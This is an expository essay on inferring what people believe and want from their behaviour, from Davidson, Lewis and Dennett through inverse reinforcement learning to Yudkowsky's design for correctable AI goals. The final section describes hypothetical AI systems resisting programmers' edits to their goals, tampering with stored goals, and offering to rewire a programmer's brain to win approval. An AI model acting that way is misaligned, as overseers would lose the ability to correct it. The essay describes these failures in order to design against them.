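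Suppose these bets show that she thinks the chance that he took the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Since the chance that he was given the drug is 0.5, her probability r that he recovers satisfies 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25. She therefore thinks the chance that he took the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The chance that he took the placebo is 0.5, so she thinks his chance of recovering without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

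Tsakas acknowledges that ordinary choices cannot confirm all the assumptions behind this method. In particular, the observer has to assume that the wife cares about the drug only for its effect on her husband's health. This is much more plausible than assuming that she doesn't care whether he recovers, but it is still an assumption about what she values. Baccelli argues more generally that any complete solution needs evidence of preferences that go beyond choices. In one approach he discusses, Mr Smith ranks hypothetical gambles, with given probabilities, over outcomes such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded". Mr Smith can say how he would rank these gambles, which resemble Ruth's guaranteed afternoons, but nobody can offer them to him.

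### Quine and Davidson on unknown languages

If choices are not enough to show what people believe and want, an observer might ask them. That helps only if the observer understands the answers, and philosophers of language found a similar problem in interpreting what people say.

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing to other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when a rabbit is there and disagrees for an owl. But *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the same answers fit the translation "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", since a rabbit's ear is present whenever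 a rabbit is.

Quine thought that if all the facts about a speaker's behaviour leave several translations open, there is no fact about which is correct. Someone who took the same view of values would say that when two accounts of what Ruth wants fit everything she could ever do, neither is uniquely correct.

Davidson, a former student of Quine's, called his version of the problem radical interpretation. He started from the fact that a person accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what the person believes. In one of his examples, a sailing boat called a ketch goes by, and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl", naming a similar kind of boat. The companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" to mean what other people call a ketch. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

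Davidson's general solution was the principle of charity, which is to interpret people by assuming they are mostly right and mostly consistent. An interpreter who holds beliefs roughly fixed in this way can work out meanings, and then identify particular mistakes. The principle extends to desires. Davidson wrote that an interpreter should try to find the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards.

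Davidson argued that interpretation is impossible without charity, because a mistake has to be about something. A person can be wrong about a rabbit only if they have enough true beliefs about rabbits for the mistake to be about rabbits. An interpreter who finds a speaker wrong about nearly everything has therefore probably misunderstood the speaker.

### Lewis's problem of Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, set out the problem in its most general form. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From these facts, which Lewis labelled P, the interpreter has to work out:

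- Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in the interpreter's language;
- his beliefs and desires, expressed in his own language;
- what the sentences of his language mean.

Lewis was not proposing a practical method. He wanted to know how physical facts settle what someone believes and wants, and the all-knowing interpreter was a way of dramatising the question. His answer was that everybody already has a rough theory of how people work, made up of common-sense platitudes. Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever best fits that theory, given P. Lewis summarised it in six principles:

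| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
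| Manifestation | What he would say normally reflects what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whichever language expresses them |

Lewis hoped to make the Rationalization Principle precise with decision theory. Whatever Karl does at a given time should have the highest expected utility according to his beliefs and desires at that time. On its own, this principle is compatible with both explanations of Ruth's crisps and with every row in the table of Mr Smith's bets.

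Lewis used a principle of charity to narrow the choice. He thought it would be uncharitable to assume that Karl simply agrees with the interpreter if Karl's life had given him different evidence. He proposed that the interpreter should look for a common way of learning from evidence that would lead each of them to their own beliefs, given the life each had lived. Similarly, there should be a common set of basic values that would produce each person's desires, given that person's beliefs.

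Suppose Ruth has eaten crisps at work for years and become sluggish about half the time. She has probably learned the odds from experience by now, so she must not mind much. But if she bought this brand for the first time today because a colleague told her it was light, it is more plausible that she falsely believes it won't make her sluggish. We need evidence from her past to tell these explanations apart, and a list of her purchases may not include it.

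The part of the principle about values is harder to accept, because assuming that Ruth shares the observer's basic values can make an unusual goal look like the result of a false belief. Lewis required only an approximate match, since upbringing affects what people value and people can acquire new tastes, such as a liking for raw eel. He didn't say how different Karl's basic values could be. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not a unique being. The effects a state of mind usually has in other people can therefore help an observer identify that state in Karl.

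Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about where to start. Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker accepts. Lewis thought this gave too much weight to language and too little to other behaviour. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one kind of action among many, and then work out what Karl's words mean.

Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all six principles, and that different compromises may then be equally good. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. Ruth's Sunday orders and weekday lapses may be another. But he refused to believe that two different accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires could both satisfy every principle perfectly. He called this an article of faith and offered no proof. If someone proved him wrong, he wrote, this would show that "we have not yet found all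 the constraints".

### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett began with prediction. To predict what a chess computer will do, an engineer could in principle calculate the path of every electron, or could work from the program's design. It is much easier to assume, as an opponent does, that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. To use it on Ruth, an observer works out what she ought to believe given what she has seen, and what she ought to want given her needs, then predicts that she will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

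Critics replied that this makes beliefs and desires depend on the observer. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and so predict correctly that it won't move. Dennett answered that this description adds nothing, since everybody could already predict that without it. With people, the stance gives predictions that would otherwise be practically impossible. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics. If they don't see that the stockbroker is buying shares, they will miss that a phone call, a written note or a nod to a colleague could all have had the same result. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if using it to describe the data is more efficient than listing all the data, even when the description has some errors.

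This answers the objection that an observer can attribute whatever beliefs they like, because most attributions would lead to bad predictions. But Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same person, each with its own exceptions, and predict about equally well. He thought there might then be no further fact about which observer was right. In that case, no fact would settle whether Ruth's weekday crisps or her Sunday orders were the exceptions.

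### Does charity assume what it should find out?

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all told the interpreter to assume that people are largely rational. But an observer who wants to know whether Ruth is making a mistake seems to need evidence about whether she is being rational. If the observer starts by assuming that she has good reasons for what she does, they can always explain her behaviour by attributing a strange enough belief or desire to her.

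The philosopher Stephen Stich pressed this objection against Dennett with the case of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer pays with a quarter, and the boy mistakenly hands back 11 cents instead of 13. An interpreter who insists on rationality has trouble saying what the boy believes. Perhaps he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the penny he handed over was worth three cents, but he might deny either if asked. Dennett replied that there may be no precise belief to find in such cases, and that the interpreter has to look at how the boy does arithmetic to explain the error. That seems right about the boy, but it means that an observer can't explain his mistake using the intentional stance alone.

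Lewis had a partial defence. His principles apply only "for the most part, more or less", and he regarded it as an empirical claim that nearly everyone's beliefs and desires fit them. Charity about evidence also allows for understandable errors. An observer can say that Ruth is wrong about a new brand of crisps, because a sensible person who had heard what she heard would be wrong too.

Temptation is harder for Lewis to explain. He allowed desires to change over time and judged each action by the person's desires at that moment. On this view, Ruth wants nuts on Sunday and crisps at four o'clock on Monday, and acts rationally both times. An interpreter could instead say that she wants nuts throughout and gives in on Monday. But the Rationalization Principle favours the first explanation because it treats both choices as rational, even before anyone looks for evidence of a mistake.

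The objection therefore shows that charity in general terms is too vague to settle which of Ruth's actions are errors. It is not a reason to give up charity, since an interpreter who assumed nothing about how her beliefs and desires affect her actions couldn't infer either one. Mindermann and Armstrong later formalised a closely related worry as a theorem about planners and reward functions.

### What reached AI research

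Ramsey has the clearest connection to early AI alignment work. In the historical notes of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Peter Norvig credit him as the first to derive numerical utilities from preferences. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning does not cite Davidson, Lewis or Dennett.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had cited Dennett earlier on a different question, in a 1979 paper about when people should attribute beliefs to machines, including thermostats. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum cited the intentional stance in a paper on how people infer each other's goals. They modelled this inference as working backwards from actions to the goals that would make those actions rational. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* built on that line of research.

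In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers applied Lewis's problem to AI systems. In his version, the interpreter has to work out a system's beliefs and desires from facts about its computations rather than from the physical facts about Karl.

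## Inverse reinforcement learning and the many rewards that fit one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning simplifies the interpreter's task by assuming that the observed agent knows how its environment works, which leaves only the agent's goals to infer. Russell posed the problem in 1998, in a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and a system learns by trial and error which policy yields the most reward. In Russell's inverse problem, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its body. From these, the observer must find the reward function that the agent is optimising.

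Russell's references include studies of foraging bees, songbirds and horses. In 1981 Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor found that horses choose the gait that uses the least energy at their speed, which suggests they are minimising energy. Ten years later Claire Farley and Taylor found that horses switch from a trot to a gallop when the forces on their muscles and bones reach a critical level. Horses carrying weights switched at a lower speed but at about the same force. An observer who had watched only unloaded horses could easily have confused the goal of saving energy with the goal of limiting these forces.

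Russell also drew on economics and decision analysis. He cited Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of firms' demand for labour, which assumed that firms plan ahead rationally, and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa on how to question people about trade-offs between their objectives. He also cited a 1992 working paper by the economist John Rust, *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality?* Bellman's principle is the basis of ideal planning in a Markov decision process.

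Ng and Russell returned to the example of bees in 2000. They wrote that a bee might weigh nectar against flying distance, wind and predators, and thought nobody could say in advance how much each counts. This was one motive for inferring rewards from behaviour. The other was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from an expert. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Neither motive concerned the risks of advanced AI.

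### Earlier inverse problems in engineering and economics

Control engineers had posed a similar problem in the 1960s. Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) addresses how to find every performance criterion that would make a given control law, such as the rule an autopilot follows, optimal. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. He found that some stable control laws are not optimal for any criterion of this kind. Casti's *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (1980) works out when two different criteria lead to the same control law. In the mid-1960s, other engineers applied the idea to people. They assumed that a human operator steering a machine was trying to optimise something, and calculated what it could be.

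In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. If he replaced engines too early he wasted money, and if he waited too long they broke down and annoyed passengers. Rust had ten years of mileage and replacement records, but no data on breakdowns. He used the replacements to infer how Zurcher thought costs rose with mileage. In a footnote, Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement strategy. He thought it was reasonable to test whether Zurcher behaved optimally, because Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and good reasons to get these decisions right.

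Rust tried several shapes for the cost curve, and his statistical tests could not reject any of them, even with 8,156 monthly observations. He preferred a straight line and a square-root curve, partly because they were simple and partly because they agreed with what else he knew about buses.

Russell's 1998 references include neither Kalman's paper nor the bus study.

### Which rewards make the observed actions optimal?

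Ng and Russell started with the easiest case. The observer knows all the states, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the agent's whole policy, and knows that the policy is optimal. Rewards depend only on the state. To simplify the notation, the observer labels the agent's chosen action a₁ in every state.

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the table under another action a. The agent's value in a state, V, is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever it goes next:

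V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

The policy is optimal exactly when the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to a₁. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the value of the next state matters. The condition is that P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives

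(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds whatever the agent does. The same is true if every state has the same reward, because the agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Suppose Ruth can work in an open-plan office (A) or a quiet room (B), and every hour she either stays or changes rooms. She always moves from A to B, then stays in B. Her value in B is r_B/(1 − γ), and her value in A is r_A + γr_B/(1 − γ). The difference is r_B − r_A, so her behaviour is optimal exactly when r_B ≥ r_A.

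Many rewards still fit Ruth's behaviour. Suppose the quiet room closes, and a manager who wants to help her can either keep her in the open-plan office or send her home, where her reward is 0.

| Reward in the open-plan office | Reward in the quiet room | Best choice for Ruth if the quiet room closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Either |
| 5 | 6 | Stay in the open-plan office |
| −1 | 1 | Go home |

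All three rows fit everything Ruth has done, but they give the manager different advice.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell considered requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one. This excludes R = 0, but it still allows rewards as close to zero as one likes. They therefore added two preferences of their own. The reward function should make the agent's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, and the rewards should be small. The resulting problem is to maximise

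Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where P(s) is the row of the table for state s. The optimality condition must hold, and no reward may exceed a fixed size R_max. A computer can solve this efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

λ controls how heavily the method penalises large rewards. As λ rises, the solution usually assigns zero reward to more states, and above a threshold it assigns zero to all of them. Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below the threshold, to get the simplest reward function that still explains something about the observed behaviour.

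For Ruth's two rooms, with R_max = 1, the method maximises 2(r_B − r_A) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B|). If λ is below 2, the answer is r_A = −1 and r_B = 1. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero. An observer who uses a λ of 1.9 will conclude that Ruth dislikes the open-plan office exactly as much as she likes the quiet room, and that she should go home if the quiet room closes. Nothing she did supports this conclusion, which comes from choosing rewards that give wide margins.

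The method did better in the experiments. In one, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid to reach a corner, the only square with a reward, and its moves sometimes took it in an unintended direction. With a suitable λ, the recovered rewards were close to the true ones. In another, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill had to rock back and forth to build up speed. Fischer (2012) reports in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the recovered reward function was very close to the true one.

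Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles the most realistic case, in which the observer sees only some of the agent's paths through the states. It keeps a collection of other policies and looks for rewards under which the agent outperforms them all. It then finds the best policy for those rewards, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

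These successes depended on what the experimenters chose to reward. A penalty on the total size of the rewards favours solutions that are zero in most states, and in the grid the true reward was zero in every state but one. The same penalty would mislead an observer if Ruth cared a little about many things.

### Reward shaping

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described another large family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. They were studying reward shaping, in which programmers add rewards to help a system learn faster. Careless shaping can change what the system learns. In an experiment by other researchers, a system learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

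Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to avoid this. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the system moves from s to s′, it gets an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On any journey, the potential the system gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving it. If the potentials are bounded, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every journey from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the optimal policy remains optimal. The researchers also proved that any addition without this form will change the optimal policy for some combination of transition probabilities and original rewards.

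For example, suppose an hour in the quiet room is worth 1 to Ruth, an hour in the open-plan office is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the quiet room has a potential of 10 and the office has a potential of 0.

| What Ruth does | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the office to the quiet room | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stays in the quiet room | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
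| Stays in the office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from the quiet room to the office | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |

Under the original rewards, Ruth enjoys being in the quiet room. Under the new ones, she enjoys arriving there, dislikes leaving, and gets nothing from the hours in between. She goes to the quiet room and stays there in either case.

Now suppose a colleague decides where Ruth starts each morning. Starting in the office is worth 9 to her either way, but starting in the quiet room is worth 10 if she enjoys being there and 0 if she enjoys only arriving. The colleague cannot find out which is true by watching Ruth in a building with a different layout, because shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are.

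An observer could exclude the new rewards by assuming, as Ng and Russell did in 2000, that rewards depend only on the current state. This is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about what Ruth can care about, and people sometimes value arriving somewhere, finishing something or winning.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

This ambiguity may not matter for apprenticeship, because the learner only has to perform about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, with weights the learner doesn't know. In driving, the features might include the car's lane and its distance from other cars.

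If w is the list of weights, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. If a learner finds a policy whose feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't have to identify the correct weights to perform about as well as the expert.

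To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert much of an advantage. Parr notes that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to k log k for k features, so adding features does not make it unmanageable.

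Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator after demonstrating several driving styles for two minutes each. In one style, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm learned to imitate this too, because it is designed to match the expert's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is desirable.

A robot that took over Ruth's work by going to the quiet room and staying there would do as well as she does under either explanation of her behaviour. But its success would not help the colleague decide where she should start the day.

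Umar Syed and Robert Schapire showed in 2007 that a learner can sometimes outperform the expert. The programmer must first specify whether more of each feature is good or bad. Their algorithm then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert under any weights that fit those specifications. Because the programmer has supplied this information, the learner can do better than an expert who drives badly in a way that all of those weights penalise.

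### Noisy choices and the Boltzmann formula

An optimal agent never makes a mistake, but people do. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, Ng and Russell themselves named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. Researchers commonly handle it by assuming that better actions are more likely but not certain:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking that action and then behaving optimally, and the sum in the denominator covers all available actions. This is the Boltzmann formula, which takes its form from physics. The number β measures how rational the agent is. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β increases, it chooses the best action more reliably.

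For the version of Ruth who knows the odds and hates feeling sluggish, nuts are worth 6 and crisps are worth 5.5. She buys nuts about 62% of the time if β is 1 and about 88% of the time if β is 4.

Noise can make a person's choices more informative. If Ruth always bought the snack she preferred, an observer could not tell whether her preference was slight or strong. Under the Boltzmann formula, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the frequency of her mistakes is evidence of how strong her preference is.

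In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this formula in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The observer gives every possible reward function a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward function. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives a probability distribution over reward functions. This lets the observer represent uncertainty about what Ruth wants, and one surprising action need not rule out any reward function. But watching Ruth cannot change the relative probabilities of two reward functions that make her actions equally likely. Rewards of 0 and 1 for her two rooms have the same effect on her behaviour as rewards of 5 and 6, so the odds between these two possibilities stay the same as in the prior.

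Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Matching an expert's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did, still leaves many possible patterns of behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the list of the route's feature totals.

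Ziebart's method differs from applying the Boltzmann formula at each junction. Suppose a driver can take a bridge, or a tunnel that leads to two further roads, and all three routes are equally good. The Boltzmann formula gives the bridge a probability of one half and each tunnel route one quarter, while Ziebart's method gives each route one third.

The team tested the method on taxi drivers. According to Fischer, the data covered 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, on a road network represented by 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The predicted routes matched about 79% of the distance that drivers travelled, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method can predict drivers' routes, but weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, since other weights and other kinds of noise might have predicted the routes about as well.

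With the Boltzmann formula, we cannot separate the size of a person's rewards from how rational the person is. If we multiply all of Ruth's rewards by 4, every Q* is also multiplied by 4, so dividing β by 4 leaves βQ* and the probability of every action unchanged. If she buys nuts rather than crisps 88% of the time, nuts may be worth 0.5 more to her than crisps with β at 4, or 2 more with β at 1. Ziebart's formula has no separate β, since adding one would only rescale the weights.

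This matters when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose Ruth buys nuts 88% of the time, a colleague buys them 62% of the time, and only one packet is left. A friend who wants to give the packet to whoever cares more cannot rely on these frequencies, because Ruth may want the nuts more, or she may just be more careful about pressing the right button.

Rust had the same problem with Zurcher. His model included costs that Zurcher could see and Rust couldn't, such as whether the service bays were full, and he gave them a distribution that leads to the same exponential formula. He could not infer the scale of these costs from the replacement decisions, so he fixed it arbitrarily. He then used the price of an engine to convert his units into money. Replacing an engine cost about 9.76 units in his estimates for four groups of buses and an average of $8,062 in Zurcher's records, so one unit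 was worth about $826. An hour in a quiet room has no recorded price that would allow a similar conversion.

### What more observation could settle

In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity remains no matter what experiments the observer performs. For instance, adding 5 to the reward in every state, or doubling all the rewards, doesn't change any optimal policy. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the observer has not seen the agent in enough environments. For example, an observer who doesn't know whether Ruth would rather go home than work in the open-plan office could find out by offering her that choice.

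Amin and Singh imagined an observer who can choose any transition probabilities and see the agent's optimal policy each time. They proved that this observer can remove the experimental ambiguity, to any chosen accuracy, with fairly few experiments. Their observer has much the same power as Ramsey's almighty experimenter. For a more realistic observer, who must choose from a fixed set of environments, they showed that always picking the most informative one next works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

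Their proof also depends on the observer knowing how much the agent discounts the future, which may be unknown in practice. Rust estimated his model twice, once assuming that Zurcher considered only the current month and once assuming that he gave almost full weight to the future. The price of an engine can be used to convert both sets of estimates into money. If Zurcher ignored the future, he must have thought that every extra 5,000 miles on an engine added about $78 to its monthly cost. If he planned ahead, about $2 was enough to explain the same replacements.

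The forward-looking version fitted the records significantly better, but Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 a month to 0.98 made almost no difference to the fit, although at 0.98 a dollar a year away is worth only about 78 cents. Managers who care less about the future and managers who think engines are expensive will both put off buying one.

Rust later proved that this kind of problem is general, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) worked out which assumptions would solve it. An economist must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved influences on choices, and the utility of one reference option, none of which can be inferred from the choices themselves. The choices can then determine the remaining utilities.

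Economists have also looked for events that affect a person's future without affecting the rewards of acting today. Suppose Ruth hears that the quiet room will close next month. The news doesn't make either room more pleasant this afternoon, so if it changes what she does today, she must be thinking about the future. In *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), Abbring and Daljord show that one restriction of this kind narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to just one. They also point out that without such restrictions, data on choices cannot prove these models wrong. The models can fit any pattern of choices, much as a zero reward function can fit any policy.

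An observer may not need to identify the rewards to answer a particular question. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, asked which predictions about new situations are the same for every set of utilities that fits the data. This is often true of predictions about the effect of adding a known subsidy to an option, but generally not of predictions about what people will do when the transition probabilities change.

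*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after an observer has unlimited data of various kinds. Suppose the observer knows the exact probability of every action of a Boltzmann-rational agent, as well as β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The observer can then determine the reward function except for potential-based shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that leave its expected reward unchanged.

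Ruth's crisps show how the second kind of change can mislead a helper. Counting their effect on her afternoon, crisps may be worth 1 to her if they make her sluggish and 10 if they don't, or 5.5 on average. Or she may not mind feeling sluggish, and crisps are worth 5.5 to her either way. Nuts are worth 6 to her, so she buys them equally often in both cases. If the manufacturer changes the recipe so that crisps no longer make anyone sluggish, she should switch to crisps in the first case and keep buying nuts in the second.

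*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this point into a general test. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that produce the same data lead to the same result in that use. By this test, it is harmless for predicting Ruth's purchases as long as the recipe stays the same, but not for choosing snacks for her under the new recipe.

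The results so far assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people who give extra weight to immediate rewards, as Ruth may do when she is hungry at four o'clock. It concludes that their behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the policy that would be best for them, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount. The problem is harder still if the observer doesn't know how people's errors arise.

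A helper could choose the option that does best in the worst remaining case, an approach that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) develops. With the new crisp recipe, this helper would buy Ruth nuts, which are certainly worth 6 to her, because crisps might be worth only 5.5. If crisps are worth 10, she loses 4 every afternoon. The helper could avoid that loss by letting her try the new crisps and seeing what she buys next.

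## Machines that hold their goals as uncertain hypotheses

A helper that lets Ruth try the new crisps and watches what she buys next is still learning what she wants, so it treats its own goal as partly unknown. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed building advanced AI on this principle in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and used "Friendly" for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them.

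Yudkowsky's system would learn mainly from what its programmers tell it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do. These two kinds of evidence are more alike than they seem, since Lewis had treated speech as a kind of action, and a listener has to allow for a speaker's mistakes just as an observer has to allow for Ruth's.

### Goals that programmers can correct

Yudkowsky started with a system that takes its goals to be correct by definition. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only the other two, which is worse by its present standards. It therefore has a reason to stop them.

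The system has no such reason to protect something that is only a means to its goals. If a helper buys nuts only because it thinks Ruth likes them, it loses nothing by finding out that she doesn't. Yudkowsky wanted a system to treat its ultimate goals the same way. It would aim at something outside itself, Friendliness, and regard its current description of Friendliness as a best guess. He called this external reference semantics.

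The way a goal is specified affects whether the system will tamper with it and whether it will accept corrections. If the system aims at whatever its memory stores under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to achieve. If it aims at a fixed description, such as "fulfil requests", it won't tamper with the description, but it won't let the programmers improve it either. If it aims at the thing that the description approximates, tampering achieves nothing, just as editing one's concept of the sky doesn't change the sky's colour. The programmers' corrections are then useful information about what the system is aiming at.

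Yudkowsky gave a numerical example. The system thinks an action X is 90% likely to be Friendly, and the programmers may approve of X, object to it or say nothing. He divided 100,000 possible worlds as follows:

| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
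| What the system should conclude | 99.86% likely to be Friendly | 99.90% likely to be unFriendly | 95.24% likely to be Friendly |

In this example, if the programmers approve of action X, it is Friendly in 72,000 of the 72,100 remaining worlds. If they say nothing, that is weak evidence that X is Friendly, because they comment on 91% of unFriendly actions but only about 80% of Friendly ones.

The system's conclusions depend on its model of its programmers. Suppose they were so polite that they objected to only a tenth of unFriendly actions. X would then be unFriendly in 8,900 of the silent worlds instead of 900, and silence would lower the probability that X is Friendly to about 67%. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which came six years later, has the same form but uses a person's actions in place of the programmers' statements. Its conclusions also depend on its model of that person.

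Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to keep consulting its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't change the system's choices, because it affects every plan equally. But it counts against any plan that would cut the system off from its programmers, since the system could then no longer correct the description.

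Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough. If some event can change the probabilities, a badly designed system may treat that event as its real goal. In one of his imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it sets out to turn the universe into copies of him. In another version, the AI has a rule that lets the programmer correct its goals. It concludes that its real goal must be to make him satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain.

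At first, the system's only reason to believe its programmers is also that they tell it to. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers are in fact reliable. The circularity does limit how far the system can trust them. If the system comes to think there is a 0.2% chance that bias has made all their assurances overconfident, no further assurance can raise its confidence above 99.8%. Ordinary mistakes by the programmers would lower its confidence only a little. A deliberate lie about its basic goals would lower it much more, because people who lied about that might also have lied about everything that could expose the lie.

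### Where the programmers' knowledge comes from

A system that treats programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness will eventually reason about how the programmers know about it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each vehicle in a city should travel at 40 miles per hour. After about four thousand such statements, an accident removes the programmers, and the AI has to choose a speed for the next vehicle. It will probably choose 40 miles per hour, because it has begun to reason about what caused the statements, and thousands of identical statements are unlikely to have unrelated causes.

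Yudkowsky called these causes of a person's moral views shapers. They include principles, such as the belief that everyone's wishes count equally, along with factual errors and rationalisations. A system that learned the shapers could predict what its programmers would say about new cases and correct some of their mistakes. Suppose a programmer tells Ruth's helper to buy nuts for her, because he wants her to feel well and wrongly believes that crisps always make people sluggish. The helper can keep his concern for Ruth, correct the false belief, and perhaps reach a different conclusion about snacks.

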